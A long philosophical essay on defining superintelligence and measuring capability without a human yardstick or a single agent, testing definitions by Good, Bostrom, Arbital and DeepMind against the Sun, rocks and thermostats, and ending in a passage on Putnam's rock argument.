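# Defining superintelligence and measuring general capability without reference to a particular agent

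## What a definition of superintelligence has to specify

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of ability far above the human level across a wide range of intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good described a machine of this kind in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word in 1998 and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and many later writers follow his definition. Researchers at AI companies now use the term for a stage after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches a person at most cognitive tasks.

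Nearly all the definitions compare a system with human beings, and most assume that the system is an agent, meaning that it receives inputs from its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Mathematical work treats an agent as a function from histories (everything it has observed and done so far) to actions. It treats the agent's environment, which is whatever the agent interacts with, as a function that returns observations and rewards for actions. Neither the comparison nor the agent is obviously essential. Capability, meaning what a system can reliably bring about or solve regardless of what it actually does, seems directly measurable. But a measure that assumes no agent and makes no comparison with humans may count things that nobody meant to include, such as the Sun, which very reliably brings about enormous effects.

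### The main definitions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) calls a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. This argument only requires the machine to surpass every engineer at machine design, so it would hold even if the machine surpassed no one at poetry.

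Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass humans at "all" intellectual activities, which is impossible if we read "all" literally. Anyone with a little practice can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine can surpass perfect play. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on a reference site that covers the safety of advanced AI, uses this game to distinguish optimal play from superhuman play. A companion entry, *Advanced agent properties*, avoids the problem by requiring performance that is strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal, across all cognitive domains.

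Three decades after Good, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, replaced Good's machine with an "intellect", which has to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. He left open how the intellect is implemented, whether as a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured cortical tissue, and whether it has conscious experience. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, one cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. An organization might overcome the second objection by improving its performance, but even if it outperformed every person at everything, including conversation, it would still not be an intellect.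 The definition contains no test for what counts as an intellect.

People now usually quote the definition in Bostrom's book, which counts any intellect as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Sotos 2021, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*). The idea is still familiar to philosophers, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats it as having been so since Bostrom's book. This definition replaces the earlier wording "smarter" with "cognitive performance", so the comparison now concerns what a system does more than a trait behind it. It also replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", which might mean the average person, the best specialist in each domain or everybody together.

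The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. In the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) describes a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, and *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo) describes one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The third form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, it does best at tasks whose parts can be completed in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organization. The three forms differ in "direct reach" because each suits different tasks, but they have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually produce the others.

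These distinctions make time and teamwork relevant to a definition that mentions neither. A speed superintelligence outperforms people only on tasks with deadlines, since a human who lived long enough could do the same work. The collective form fits poorly with the 1998 exclusion of organizations. Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to perform far better overall, across many very general domains, than any existing cognitive system. Present-day organizations don't meet that standard, but they are no longer ruled out for being made of many minds.

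Arbital's account does without scores altogether. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. For estimates this means that you cannot foresee the direction of its mistakes. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to predict that it will guess 10% too high, because any reasoning that exposes the bias is open to the system as well. For plans it means that you cannot find a better one. If U stands for the agent's own preferences, π for the plan it selects and π′ for any plan that a human can think of, then the expected value of U under π is at least as high as under π′:

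E[U | π] ≥ E[U | π′]

An agent that meets both conditions relative to all of humanity, in all domains, is on this account "almost surely superintelligent".

The condition on estimates is modeled on the price of a heavily traded share, which can be wrong, but outsiders cannot reliably predict a 10% correction over the next month. Corporations fail this test because outsiders can often see their mistakes. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom many people in the market had recognized as a mistake for years. A commenter on the Arbital entry accepted that corporations are not superintelligences in Bostrom's sense but doubted that efficiency matters much, because neither the safety problem nor economic value changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. On this view, efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary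 for almost none. The reply was that efficiency separates important superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations, and that it gives a short answer to people who expect a very powerful AI to miss a plan that they can see themselves. The commenter seems to have the stronger case on the definition, since Arbital itself allows that a system can be strongly superhuman and still inefficient if it shocks the masters of a game with its strength but occasionally plays a move that they can see is wrong.

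*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It builds on *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), whose top level compares a system with individual experts. The newer definition excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman only at playing Go and predicting protein structures.

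The DeepMind researchers also noticed that people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task. The researchers therefore limit the humans in the comparison to the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It would therefore have about a year to outperform hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work.

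Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, on which a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. This is close to efficiency, which Arbital also describes as the stage at which human advice no longer improves a system's results. They rejected this definition partly because the bar could be much higher, since people may be able to amplify their own abilities with AI. Readers might also take it to mean that humans are obsolete, when someone would still have to get the system to produce results that people value. Their preferred definition conveys how capable a superintelligent system would be, but it cannot serve as a test because nobody can assemble the experts of 2010 and run the comparison.

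### Intelligence, capability and power

These definitions all concern how well a system thinks or performs, not how much it controls. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, from the peripheral systems through which it acts on the world. Joseph Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet state security apparatus and used it to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done with the same brain in Switzerland.

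The move to Switzerland would remove Stalin's power, his actual command over people and resources, without changing his intelligence, the quality of his reasoning and planning. Capability depends on what one counts as part of the system. Stalin alone could devise a purge in either country, while Stalin and the apparatus together could also carry one out, and had that capability even in years when they did not use it.

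Sotos's other example is an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, a peripheral system whose central system has zero intelligence. Ranking systems by the size of their effects would put the asteroid far above Stalin and above Einstein.

### Five things to fix

A definition of superintelligence has to specify the system being judged, the tasks, how to weight the results across tasks, what to compare the combined result with, and the threshold the system has to pass. Bostrom's 2014 definition specifies some of these more fully than others.

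The definition covers "any intellect", which can be a computer, a brain or a network. It does not specify whether the intellect includes the instruments, databases and assistants it works with.

The tasks are the "domains of interest", presumably of interest to people. Genewein and colleagues consider the same kind of restriction, to tasks of current and future human interest, for readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad. The definition thus refers to humans twice, as the standard of comparison and as the judges of what is worth doing. Replacing the standard of comparison but keeping the list of domains would remove only one of these references.

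The yardstick is the cognitive performance of humans. The threshold has two components, because the system must exceed humans "greatly" and must do so in "virtually all" domains. Some notation helps here. Let s(x, d) be the performance of system x in domain d, let h be the human standard, and let w give the share of the total weight that a set of domains carries. Then x is a superintelligence if

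w({d : s(x, d) ≥ s(h, d) + m}) ≥ 1 − e

where m is the required margin and e the share of exceptions that one tolerates. Bostrom's wording supplies no number for either, and the proper reading of "greatly" and "virtually all" is a dispute in its own right.

The definition does not specify a weighting. Good's did not need one, because if e is zero, a system has to lead in every domain and therefore leads under any weighting. If e is above zero, someone has to decide how much each exception counts. The natural default is to count every domain equally, but then whoever draws up the list of domains sets the weighting, even unintentionally, by choosing how finely to divide them. Sotos illustrates Bostrom's definition with a diagram of 20 domains in which an imaginary superintelligence beats humans in all but three, or 85%. If a critic splits each of those three into five narrower domains and humans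 lead in all 15, the system leads in only 17 of 32, or 53%, although its abilities haven't changed.

The other definitions fill the same five places differently.

| Definition | System judged | Tasks | Weighting | Yardstick | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine | All intellectual activities | Not needed | Any one person, however clever | Far surpasses |
| Bostrom, 1998 | An intellect of any material | Practically every field | Not stated | The best human brains | Much smarter |
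| Arbital | An agent with preferences | All domains | Not needed | The best prediction or plan that any human can produce | No foreseeable bias, no better plan |
| Genewein and colleagues | An AI system, possibly millions of instances | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Not stated | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and the technology of 2010 | Reliably outperforms, in about a tenth of the time or less |

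Every entry under "yardstick" refers to people. The entries under "system judged" vary more, and only Arbital's makes preferences part of the definition. *Position: Levels of AGI* offers some precedent for leaving preferences out. It lists performance, generality and autonomy as separate attributes for researchers to quantify. Treating autonomy as separate lets one rate how well and how widely a system performs without first establishing that it acts on its own.

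### Two senses of "without reference to a particular agent"

A definition of superintelligence might avoid reference to a particular agent by measuring a system against something other than a person, an organization or another AI model. It might also do so by not requiring the capability to belong to any single agent. People have different reasons for wanting each.

Comparison with humans provides no unit for measuring ability far above the human level, which is the argument for a measure that doesn't refer to any agent. Arbital arranges ability into stages and illustrates most of them with chess. In 1966 a program could do nothing that a human master could not. By 1991 a program on a home computer played about evenly with a strong amateur, by 2006 programs always beat humans, and around 2016 human advice was ceasing to help them. Each of these stages describes a relation between a program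 and people. Once a program always wins, its results against humans can't distinguish it from a stronger program. Only the last stage, optimal play, is defined by the game without reference to any player. Computers had reached that stage in checkers by 2007.

Tasks also differ in how much room they leave above the human level. In arithmetic, a computer can be billions of times faster than a person, so one can state a ratio. In noughts and crosses there is no room. For a problem that no human could solve, the human score is zero, and no multiple of zero describes the system that solves it. The summary in *Superintelligence 5* similarly says of the quality form that it is not obvious how one would multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor. The margin m in the formula above therefore has a clear meaning in some domains and none in others.

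Comparing a system with a larger group of humans raises the threshold but doesn't solve the problem. The ten-year team of experts sets a single mark, so two systems that both pass it remain unranked. Genewein and colleagues list measuring general intelligence in the superhuman range with a finite, practical benchmark as an unsolved problem. Engineers faced a milder version of this problem when they rated engines in horsepower. Ideally, capability would have a unit like the watt, which isn't defined by reference to an animal. Genewein and colleagues draw on a formal score by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. The score doesn't use humans as a standard, but it still measures an agent.

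The case for defining capability without reference to a single agent starts from systems that have no clear centre. A definition that begins with an intellect requires its user to find that intellect first, which might be impossible in such systems even when their capability is obvious. Genewein and colleagues describe several kinds of system that might arise from large numbers of AGI agents. Some would have an obvious centre, such as a collective of copies of one base system that reports to a single planner. Others would work more like a market, in which auctions and price signals coordinate agents that each respond to local incentives. Such a system might solve problems of allocation and discovery in ways that no participant understands. Nobody need have designed it, and none of its members need have the ability of the whole. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* starts from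 a comparable idea, the philosopher Susan Schneider's "Global Brain", which is a global interconnected superintelligence.

Arbital's definition of superintelligence applies only in part to something that has no goals. Its condition on estimates applies easily to a market price, but its condition on plans requires preferences. The entry acknowledges that asset markets have no analogue of the condition on plans, because prices do not choose among strategies. Nobody knows how to get a liquid market to design a thorium reactor simply by funding the trading. Arbital's remarks on corporations are a weaker objection to applying the definition to things without goals, because they concern how badly existing organizations perform and leave open what a better one could do.

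"No single agent" can also mean many agents, as in a market of AI systems, or none at all. Arbital calls a hypothetical program an "advanced nonagent" if it is cognitively powerful but does not go through the usual cycle of observing, learning, modelling consequences and acting. If such programs can count as superintelligent, the definition needs a criterion other than agency.

A definition of superintelligence can avoid a human yardstick without avoiding reference to an agent, and vice versa. The Legg-Hutter score has no human yardstick but presupposes an agent. Calling a market of AI systems superintelligent because it outperforms the experts of 2010 uses a human yardstick but doesn't require a single agent. Bostrom's first definition required an "intellect", which excluded companies by stipulation and would have excluded the Sun in the same way. A definition that avoids both a human yardstick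 and an agent gives up that word, so its tasks, weighting and threshold have to determine what is excluded.

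## What happens when the Sun and other natural bodies are judged by what they can do

Two small changes to Bostrom's 2014 definition are enough to let the Sun in. Replace "intellect" with "system", so that a market of AI programs can qualify even though it has no centre. Then replace "cognitive performance" with "capabilities", so that people can judge the system by its results without first deciding whether it thinks. The altered definition supports a short argument:

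1. A system is superintelligent if its capabilities far exceed those of humanity.
2. The Sun does many things that humanity cannot do.
3. Therefore the Sun is superintelligent.

Almost nobody would accept the conclusion that the Sun is superintelligent, so either a premise is false or it lacks a restriction that people take for granted. The argument is a useful test of definitions even if nobody believes it. HackerNoon's *Physical Foundations of the Solar Superintelligence* does call the Sun superintelligent, but it bases this on the Sun's internal organization, which it places dozens of orders of magnitude above that of any brain. Even if that were true, the Sun could be that complicated without being good at anything.

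### How far the Sun exceeds humanity

The Sun radiates energy at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, while humanity uses energy from all sources at about 2 × 10¹³ watts. In one second, the Sun emits more energy than humanity would use in 600,000 years at the present rate. It also holds the planets in their orbits and keeps the Earth's oceans from freezing over. It has shone reliably for more than four billion years.

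Other things also outdo us in some way. A mature hurricane releases heat at roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ watts as its water vapour condenses, about 30 times the human figure. A rock has almost no power output, but it can stay in one place for ten thousand years, which no person can do. A thermostat is not a natural body, but it is a useful comparison because it controls something. It will keep a room close to a chosen temperature all night better than a person adjusting the valve by hand.

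Ranking bodies by power per kilogram would put a person above the Sun, but it would not solve the problem, because it would also put a log fire above the person. The Sun produces only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a resting human body produces more than one. A log fire releases thousands of watts per kilogram of wood.

The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because whether the Sun is ahead overall depends on the list of tasks. People can do many things that the Sun cannot, such as multiplying numbers and translating letters. But suppose the list contains 1,000 intellectual tasks, all of which people do better, and 99,000 tasks that each involve lighting up a different asteroid. The Sun then leads at 99% of the tasks, which is "virtually all" on most readings. As with the domains in Sotos's diagram, the result depends on how finely the tasks are divided. The first premise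 gives no reason to prefer one division to another, which is why the obvious repairs all restrict the capabilities that count.

The table shows whether each of the four things keeps any superhuman capability under five such restrictions.

| Capabilities that count | The Sun | A hurricane | A rock | A thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Yes | Yes | Yes, at staying put | Yes, at steady temperature |
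| Only cognitive tasks | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Only the pursuit of goals | No, unless one reads a goal into it | No, with the same proviso | No | Yes, if its setting is a goal |
| Only tasks set by others | No | No | Yes, as a paperweight | Yes, for one task |
| Only success over a wide range of tasks | No, unless physical effects fill the list | No, with the same proviso | No | No |
| Only flexible response to changed conditions | In one respect | Hardly | No | In one respect |

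### Only cognitive tasks

The simplest fix is to restore Bostrom's word "cognitive" and count only cognitive tasks. The Sun, the hurricane and the rock then no longer outperform people, because shining, blowing and lying still are not cognitive tasks. But this requires an account of what makes a task cognitive. According to *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, anyone who defines intelligence as success on cognitive tasks has "just hidden the mystery under the rug".

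One way to define a cognitive task is as a task that people have to think to do. This brings human beings back into the definition, and it classifies tasks by how people do them, even though another system might do them differently. For example, an astronomer has to calculate where a comet will be next year, but the comet gets there without calculating. Whether the comet has solved the astronomer's problem depends on when a physical process counts as computing, which philosophers have also asked about rocks and waterfalls.

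Another answer is that cognition consists of taking something in, processing it and putting something out. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (Itoh, 2025) defines intelligence in roughly this way, as an entity with structures for doing these three things with information or matter. In the formal version, the universe is a finite set of elements and the entity is a subset of it. Input occurs when elements move from the rest of the universe into some part of the entity, processing when they move from one part of the entity to another, and output when they leave it.

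Itoh notes that a pile of sand has input, processing and output, since the wind acts on it, its grains shift, and some of the sand blows away. He holds that a single hydrogen atom does not qualify on an ordinary reading, because its nucleus and electron don't correspond to any of the three, but he concedes that it would on a broad reading. The Sun seems a clearer case than either. Dust and comets fall into it, currents carry gas between its layers, and it emits light and charged particles. A hurricane takes in moist air, condenses the vapour and drops rain.

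Itoh acknowledges that the definition counts a sand pile as intelligent, and he accepts this flaw. He wants a broad definition because complex abilities such as recognizing language arise from combinations of simple ones such as reflexes, so he counts the simple ones as intelligence too. He thinks the flaw is negligible in practice because nobody who wanted to build an intelligence would start with a pile of sand. This is a fair defence for an engineer choosing components, but it doesn't help someone judge whether an existing system is intelligent, let alone superintelligent.

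Adding degrees to Itoh's definition would probably worsen the problem that the Sun poses for it. He proposes a quantity called activity, which measures how much an intelligence interacts with other things over a period of time. A computer that is switched off has zero activity, while a living animal has high activity from birth to death. Activity can therefore distinguish a running program from a stopped one. But the Sun's constant output, which caused the original problem, has continued since the Sun formed, so it would presumably score higher than any animal.

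### Goals

Another fix is to count a result only if the system was pursuing it. The Sun lights the asteroids without trying to, and a hurricane flattens a town without aiming at it, so neither result counts. This restriction matches how people usually talk about intelligence, and it easily excludes the rock.

Requiring a goal does not clearly exclude the thermostat, whose setting looks like a very simple goal. *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (Greer, 2026) reports that the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a thermostat displays intelligence. If a setting counts as a goal, it is harder to deny that natural bodies have goals. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target*, a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, described stars as optimization processes that maximize entropy production, and one could easily go on to call that the star's goal. Excluding the Sun therefore requires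 a stricter test for goals than whether a thing can be described as having one.

The larger problem with requiring goals is that it makes the definition depend on an agent again. It excludes the Sun, but it also excludes markets of AI programs and Arbital's "advanced nonagents", which are part of the reason people wanted a definition without an agent.

Greer first tries to define intelligence without goals. He says an entity has intelligence if it "behaves correctly, inside of the model for which it is defined". A rock, for example, behaves correctly when it sits on the ground and slowly decays, or when it sinks after someone throws it into a lake. A rock that floated would be behaving unintelligently for a rock, unless people recognized a new type of rock for which floating was correct, as they do with pumice. Greer suggests that a rock has very small amounts of both intelligence and unintelligence,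 while humans have much larger amounts of both.

By this standard the Sun and every other natural body behave perfectly, because physicists revise their model of a thing when the thing departs from it. The pumice seemed to behave incorrectly, but it was the description of the pumice that was wrong. A standard that nothing in nature can fail to meet also can't explain why a rock's intelligence should be small. The rock behaves more correctly than people, who often make mistakes such as putting their hands on hot stoves. The difference in intelligence must come from something else, perhaps the number of different ways a person can go right or wrong.

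Greer adds that intelligence would also require intention, or deliberate acts. That excludes the rock, but it makes his definition a version of the repair by goals. It also fits poorly with his claim that an if-then-else statement in a program is intelligent when it branches as it should, since the statement has no intentions. His stated aim is to qualify intelligence more than to quantify it, so he may not need the amounts, but a definition of superintelligence does.

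### Tasks set by others

Greer's rock succeeds because we judge it by a standard taken from its own nature. One could instead require that somebody else set the task, without regard to what the system would have done anyway. We can't get the Sun to boil a particular kettle by a set time. It warms the Earth, but it would do so even if we asked it to stop.

This restriction excludes the Sun and the hurricane because nobody can give them instructions. It doesn't exclude the thermostat, which accepts one kind of instruction, a temperature, and carries it out. Nor does it exclude the rock, because anyone can set a rock the task of holding down a pile of papers, and it will do this for longer than any person could. We could credit whoever put the rock on the papers instead of the rock, and credit a person who boils the kettle with a large mirror and sunlight instead of the Sun, but this requires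 a way of dividing credit between a system and its user, which the definition hasn't supplied.

The restriction also penalizes capable systems that don't respond to us. An alien intellect that ignored all our messages would fail every task we set it, even though its refusal is not evidence of inability. Evaluators can avoid this problem by placing the system in a situation instead of giving it an instruction, and then measuring how well it does.

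*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) takes this approach, using the same kind of agents and environments as Legg and Hutter. It treats the environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns the higher total reward in it, regardless of the margin, and a mathematical rule called an ultrafilter determines which sets of environments are large enough to win. In principle, any task can become an environment. For example, one environment could reward good translations and another could reward correct analyses of how proteins fold.

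An anonymous reviewer who objected to Alexander's model asked whether his definition could compare the intelligence of weather systems or stars. Alexander replies that the definition applies to functions of a particular kind, and a star is not a function. Someone could still contrive an agent whose actions depend on a star's behaviour, for example by having its nth action record whether the number of sunspots rose or fell in the nth month. Alexander conjectures that such an agent would compare unfavourably with any decent AGI according to most electorates not contrived for the purpose.

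The first half of this reply is correct but does little to distinguish a star from a person or a computer, since they are not functions either. In each case, someone has to decide which movements count as actions and which parts of the surroundings count as observations. A computer's designers have already made that choice, but for a star, the person doing the comparison has to make it. The more interesting second half is the conjecture that the star would lose even after someone had made that choice. Alexander offers no proof, and nobody can check the conjecture by running the comparison, because it requires a kind of ultrafilter that no one can write down. Mathematicians have proved that this is impossible, although they know such ultrafilters exist.

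### A wide range of tasks

Another result in Alexander's paper shows why the star might lose. For any single environment and any agent, however clever, there is a second agent that earns exactly the same total reward there while ignoring everything it observes. The second agent repeats a fixed list of the actions the first agent took. Since the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produce the same results, it earns the same reward.

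The Sun's impressive record is therefore weak evidence of anything like intelligence. The Sun does extremely well in situations that reward what it does anyway, and Alexander's result shows that in any single situation, a blind sequence of actions can match the best possible agent. Telling such a sequence from an agent requires varying the situation.

Testing agents in varied environments can separate those that use their observations from those that ignore them. Suppose each environment poses ten yes-or-no questions, displays the correct answer before each one and rewards a correct reply. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and so 1,024 such environments. An agent that copies what it sees gets full marks in all of them. An agent that ignores its observations gives the same ten replies every time, so it gets full marks in exactly one environment and averages five out of ten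 over the whole set. Compared environment by environment, the copying agent wins 1,023 and ties one. Agents built from sunspot records or the behaviour of a rock also ignore their observations, so even simple copying is enough to beat them.

Requiring breadth also excludes the thermostat, which no other restriction in the table clearly does. It excludes AlphaGo too, as Genewein and colleagues wanted. This makes it the most effective of the five repairs, and it does not use humans as a standard.

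The asteroids showed the weakness of this repair, which is that a list can be very long and still contain only variations on one task. "A wide range" therefore has to mean tasks that differ in kind, and someone has to judge which differences matter. Alexander's phrase about contrived electorates refers to the same difficulty. His definition allows any infinite sequence of environments, including one that consists only of games against chess programs. Someone could also assemble a sequence that rewards exactly what the star does. Alexander accepts that different electorates might measure different types of intelligence and rank the same agents differently. So this repair depends on judging which collections of tasks are contrived, much as the first depended on judging which tasks are cognitive. It is still an improvement, because a few odd tasks need not change the judgement of a whole collection.

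### Flexible response to changed conditions

The copying agent beats the blind one because its actions depend on what it observes. The LessWrong post on adaptive control bases its definition of intelligence on that dependence, without a list of tasks. It defines intelligence as the degree to which a system uses information and feedback to direct energy and other resources into useful work under changing conditions, while maintaining itself or its goals and keeping its future options open.

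The post describes a wildfire, a hurricane and a bomb as "energetic, not smart". A bomb releases more energy in a second than a mathematician uses in a week, but the mathematician directs energy much better. A rock has essentially no intelligence because it neither senses nor reallocates anything. A fire has very slightly more because it responds to the fuel around it, and a thermostat has a tiny amount because it uses energy only when a measurement shows the need. Plants come next, with a real but narrow intelligence, since they open and close the pores in their leaves and divide growth between roots and shoots.

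The post doesn't place the Sun on this scale, and the Sun is harder to place than a fire. If fusion in its core speeds up, the core heats up and expands, which slows the fusion again. This feedback has kept the Sun fairly steady for billions of years. If the thermostat gets its tiny score for closing a feedback loop, the Sun seems to qualify for one too. One difference is that the thermostat has a separate part that measures the temperature, whereas in the Sun the gas that heats up is also the gas that responds. This may justify treating them differently, but then the definition depends on how a system is built as well as on how it responds.

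The clause about future options works better. A fire uses up the fuel it depends on. A hurricane cools the sea that supplies its heat, and it cannot seek out warmer water. The Sun burns its hydrogen without saving any. None of them can spend energy now to have more choices later, as a squirrel does when it stores nuts for the winter.

These exclusions create problems. "Useful work" has to be useful to someone or something, and the full definition refers to the system's goals, so this is partly the repair by goals again. The definition also gives more weight to adaptation than to accomplishment. People would want to call a program superintelligent if it answered any scientific question correctly, even if it never learned anything new and did nothing to preserve itself. By this definition, a bacterium might surpass that program in several respects.

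### Intelligence on the scale of a planet

None of these repairs rules out a system merely because it is enormous or undesigned. Some astrobiologists propose that intelligence can exist on the scale of a whole planet. They mean that a planet's living things, or its technology, acquire knowledge collectively and that this knowledge becomes part of how its atmosphere, oceans and other systems work together. Earlier, the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky thought that life as a whole had always involved some collective cognitive activity, and the Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis held that life keeps the Earth habitable through feedback.

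The proposal differs from the Sun argument because it does not judge a planet by its energy. It requires properties such as networks that carry information with meaning for the system, the ability to adapt, and processes by which the system maintains itself. A planet with a mature biosphere has these properties, while a lifeless planet lacks most of them however much sunlight it receives. On this view, industrial Earth has them to a lesser degree than Earth did before industry, because its technology undermines the conditions that sustain the whole system. The planet has therefore become less intelligent in this sense, even though its inhabitants have become far more powerful. The international response to the damage that industrial chemicals did to the ozone layer is a first sign of improvement, although individual governments made the decisions.

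The Sun's only role in Gaia is to supply energy. Margulis described Gaia as a property that emerges from the interaction of organisms, the planet and an energy source, the Sun.

A biosphere may not know anything. Biologists objected early on that the Gaia hypothesis brought purpose into evolution and that natural selection had no obvious way to produce planetary regulation, and it is still uncertain how well the feedbacks work. Proponents of planetary intelligence also deliberately stretch the words "knowledge" and "cognition", which people usually apply to individuals. But they say what a planet would need to qualify, so one can reject their conclusion about the Earth and still use their reasons for excluding the Sun.

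### What the argument refutes

The argument defeats the wording that counts every capability of every system, but it does not refute Bostrom's concept, because his definition does not support the first premise. Anyone who adopts that wording to stay neutral has to restrict it, and the restrictions that work best rely on a judgement about which tasks matter or a condition on how the system responds.

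Human rulers are a harder case than the Sun for anyone trying to separate intelligence from power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, accepts that he had basically defined intelligence as power and that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. A ruler has goals, acts in many domains and adapts to circumstances, so he passes most of the tests that the Sun fails. A definition that excludes the Sun may therefore still conflate intelligence with power.

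In the post *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky judges an intelligence by how well it steers the future toward outcomes it prefers. A commenter pointed out that being much richer would help with this as much as being cleverer. One reply suggested separating intelligence from power by holding resources fixed. If two programs have the same computers and tools, the more intelligent one gets more done. If the same program runs with two different sets of resources, any difference in results is a difference in power.

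The Sun clearly does badly on this test. A competent planner who could direct the Sun's output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts at will could do vastly more with it than the Sun does, while the Sun does no better than any other ball of gas of the same mass and composition. The objection in the thread was that resources are often hard to compare. A new AI that can only talk to people and a man with a stock of powerful weapons have very different resources, and which set is better depends partly on how clever each is. To judge a ruler, one would also have to decide whether his officials' loyalty was a resource he was given or something he gained through his intelligence.

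Distinguishing intelligence from power leaves open how closely they are related. Patel thinks that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that lead people to cooperate, and notes that physicists don't run the world. He expects intelligence to matter more for groups, since individual IQ correlates only modestly with income, while national IQ correlates strongly with how nations fare. A commenter replied that thousands of copies of one very capable AI could cooperate in a way no group of people can, combining the advantages of a group and a single mind. *The Power of Intelligence* points out that people also often infer power from intelligence, assuming without argument that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power.

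Someone could still consistently accept the argument and call the Sun superintelligent. But the word would no longer support the inferences people use it for, such as Good's inference that a superintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because nobody can infer from the Sun's output that it will design anything.

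## When a physical process counts as solving a problem

An astronomer calculates a comet's orbit, and the comet follows it. Whether the comet also solves the astronomer's problem depends on what counts as giving an answer. Anyone who measures capability by outputs alone has to decide first which physical events are answers and what each event stands for. If they can choose what the events stand for after seeing them, almost any process will count as giving the right answers.

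Alexander imagines an agent built from sunspot counts. If a rise in the count always means yes and a fall always means no, the agent gets about half of a long, evenly mixed list of yes-or-no questions right. But if the examiner can decide separately for each month what a rise means, some code makes every reply correct. For 100 questions, that code consists of 100 choices, and the examiner needs to know all 100 answers to choose correctly.

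Philosophers took up this problem to find out whether a mind could be a program. Their arguments also apply to capability, but some results that are troubling for a theory of mind are harmless for a measure of what a system can do.

### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system, such as a rock, is subject to outside influences. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. In the simplest case, it has no inputs or outputs.

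The argument needs a definition of implementation, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs. A physical system implements an automaton during some period if there is a mapping f from its physical states to the automaton's states that preserves the transitions. Whenever the system is in a physical state p, this must cause it to move to a state q such that the automaton's rule leads from f(p) to f(q). Putnam then argues as follows:

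1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks is always reaching it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
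4. Define the physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and the physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Map a to A and b to B.
5. The rock now goes through abababa, as the automaton requires. Putnam adds that the laws of nature and the conditions around the rock determine each change, so that each state causes the next.

These steps are the same whichever automaton is chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the method with a rock warming in the morning sun, whose successive temperatures alternately represent 0 and 1. The table extends the example to seven readings and two machines, one that alternates between states and one that moves from A to B and stays there.

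| Time | Rock's temperature | Alternating machine | Machine that switches once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 10.0 °C | A | A |
| 12:01 | 10.1 °C | B | B |
| 12:02 | 10.2 °C | A | B |
| 12:03 | 10.3 °C | B | B |
| 12:04 | 10.4 °C | A | B |
| 12:05 | 10.5 °C | B | B |
| 12:06 | 10.6 °C | A | B |

There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label seven temperatures with two letters, one for each possible seven-step history of a two-state machine. A rock that passes through seven distinguishable temperatures in a row can therefore match any such history.

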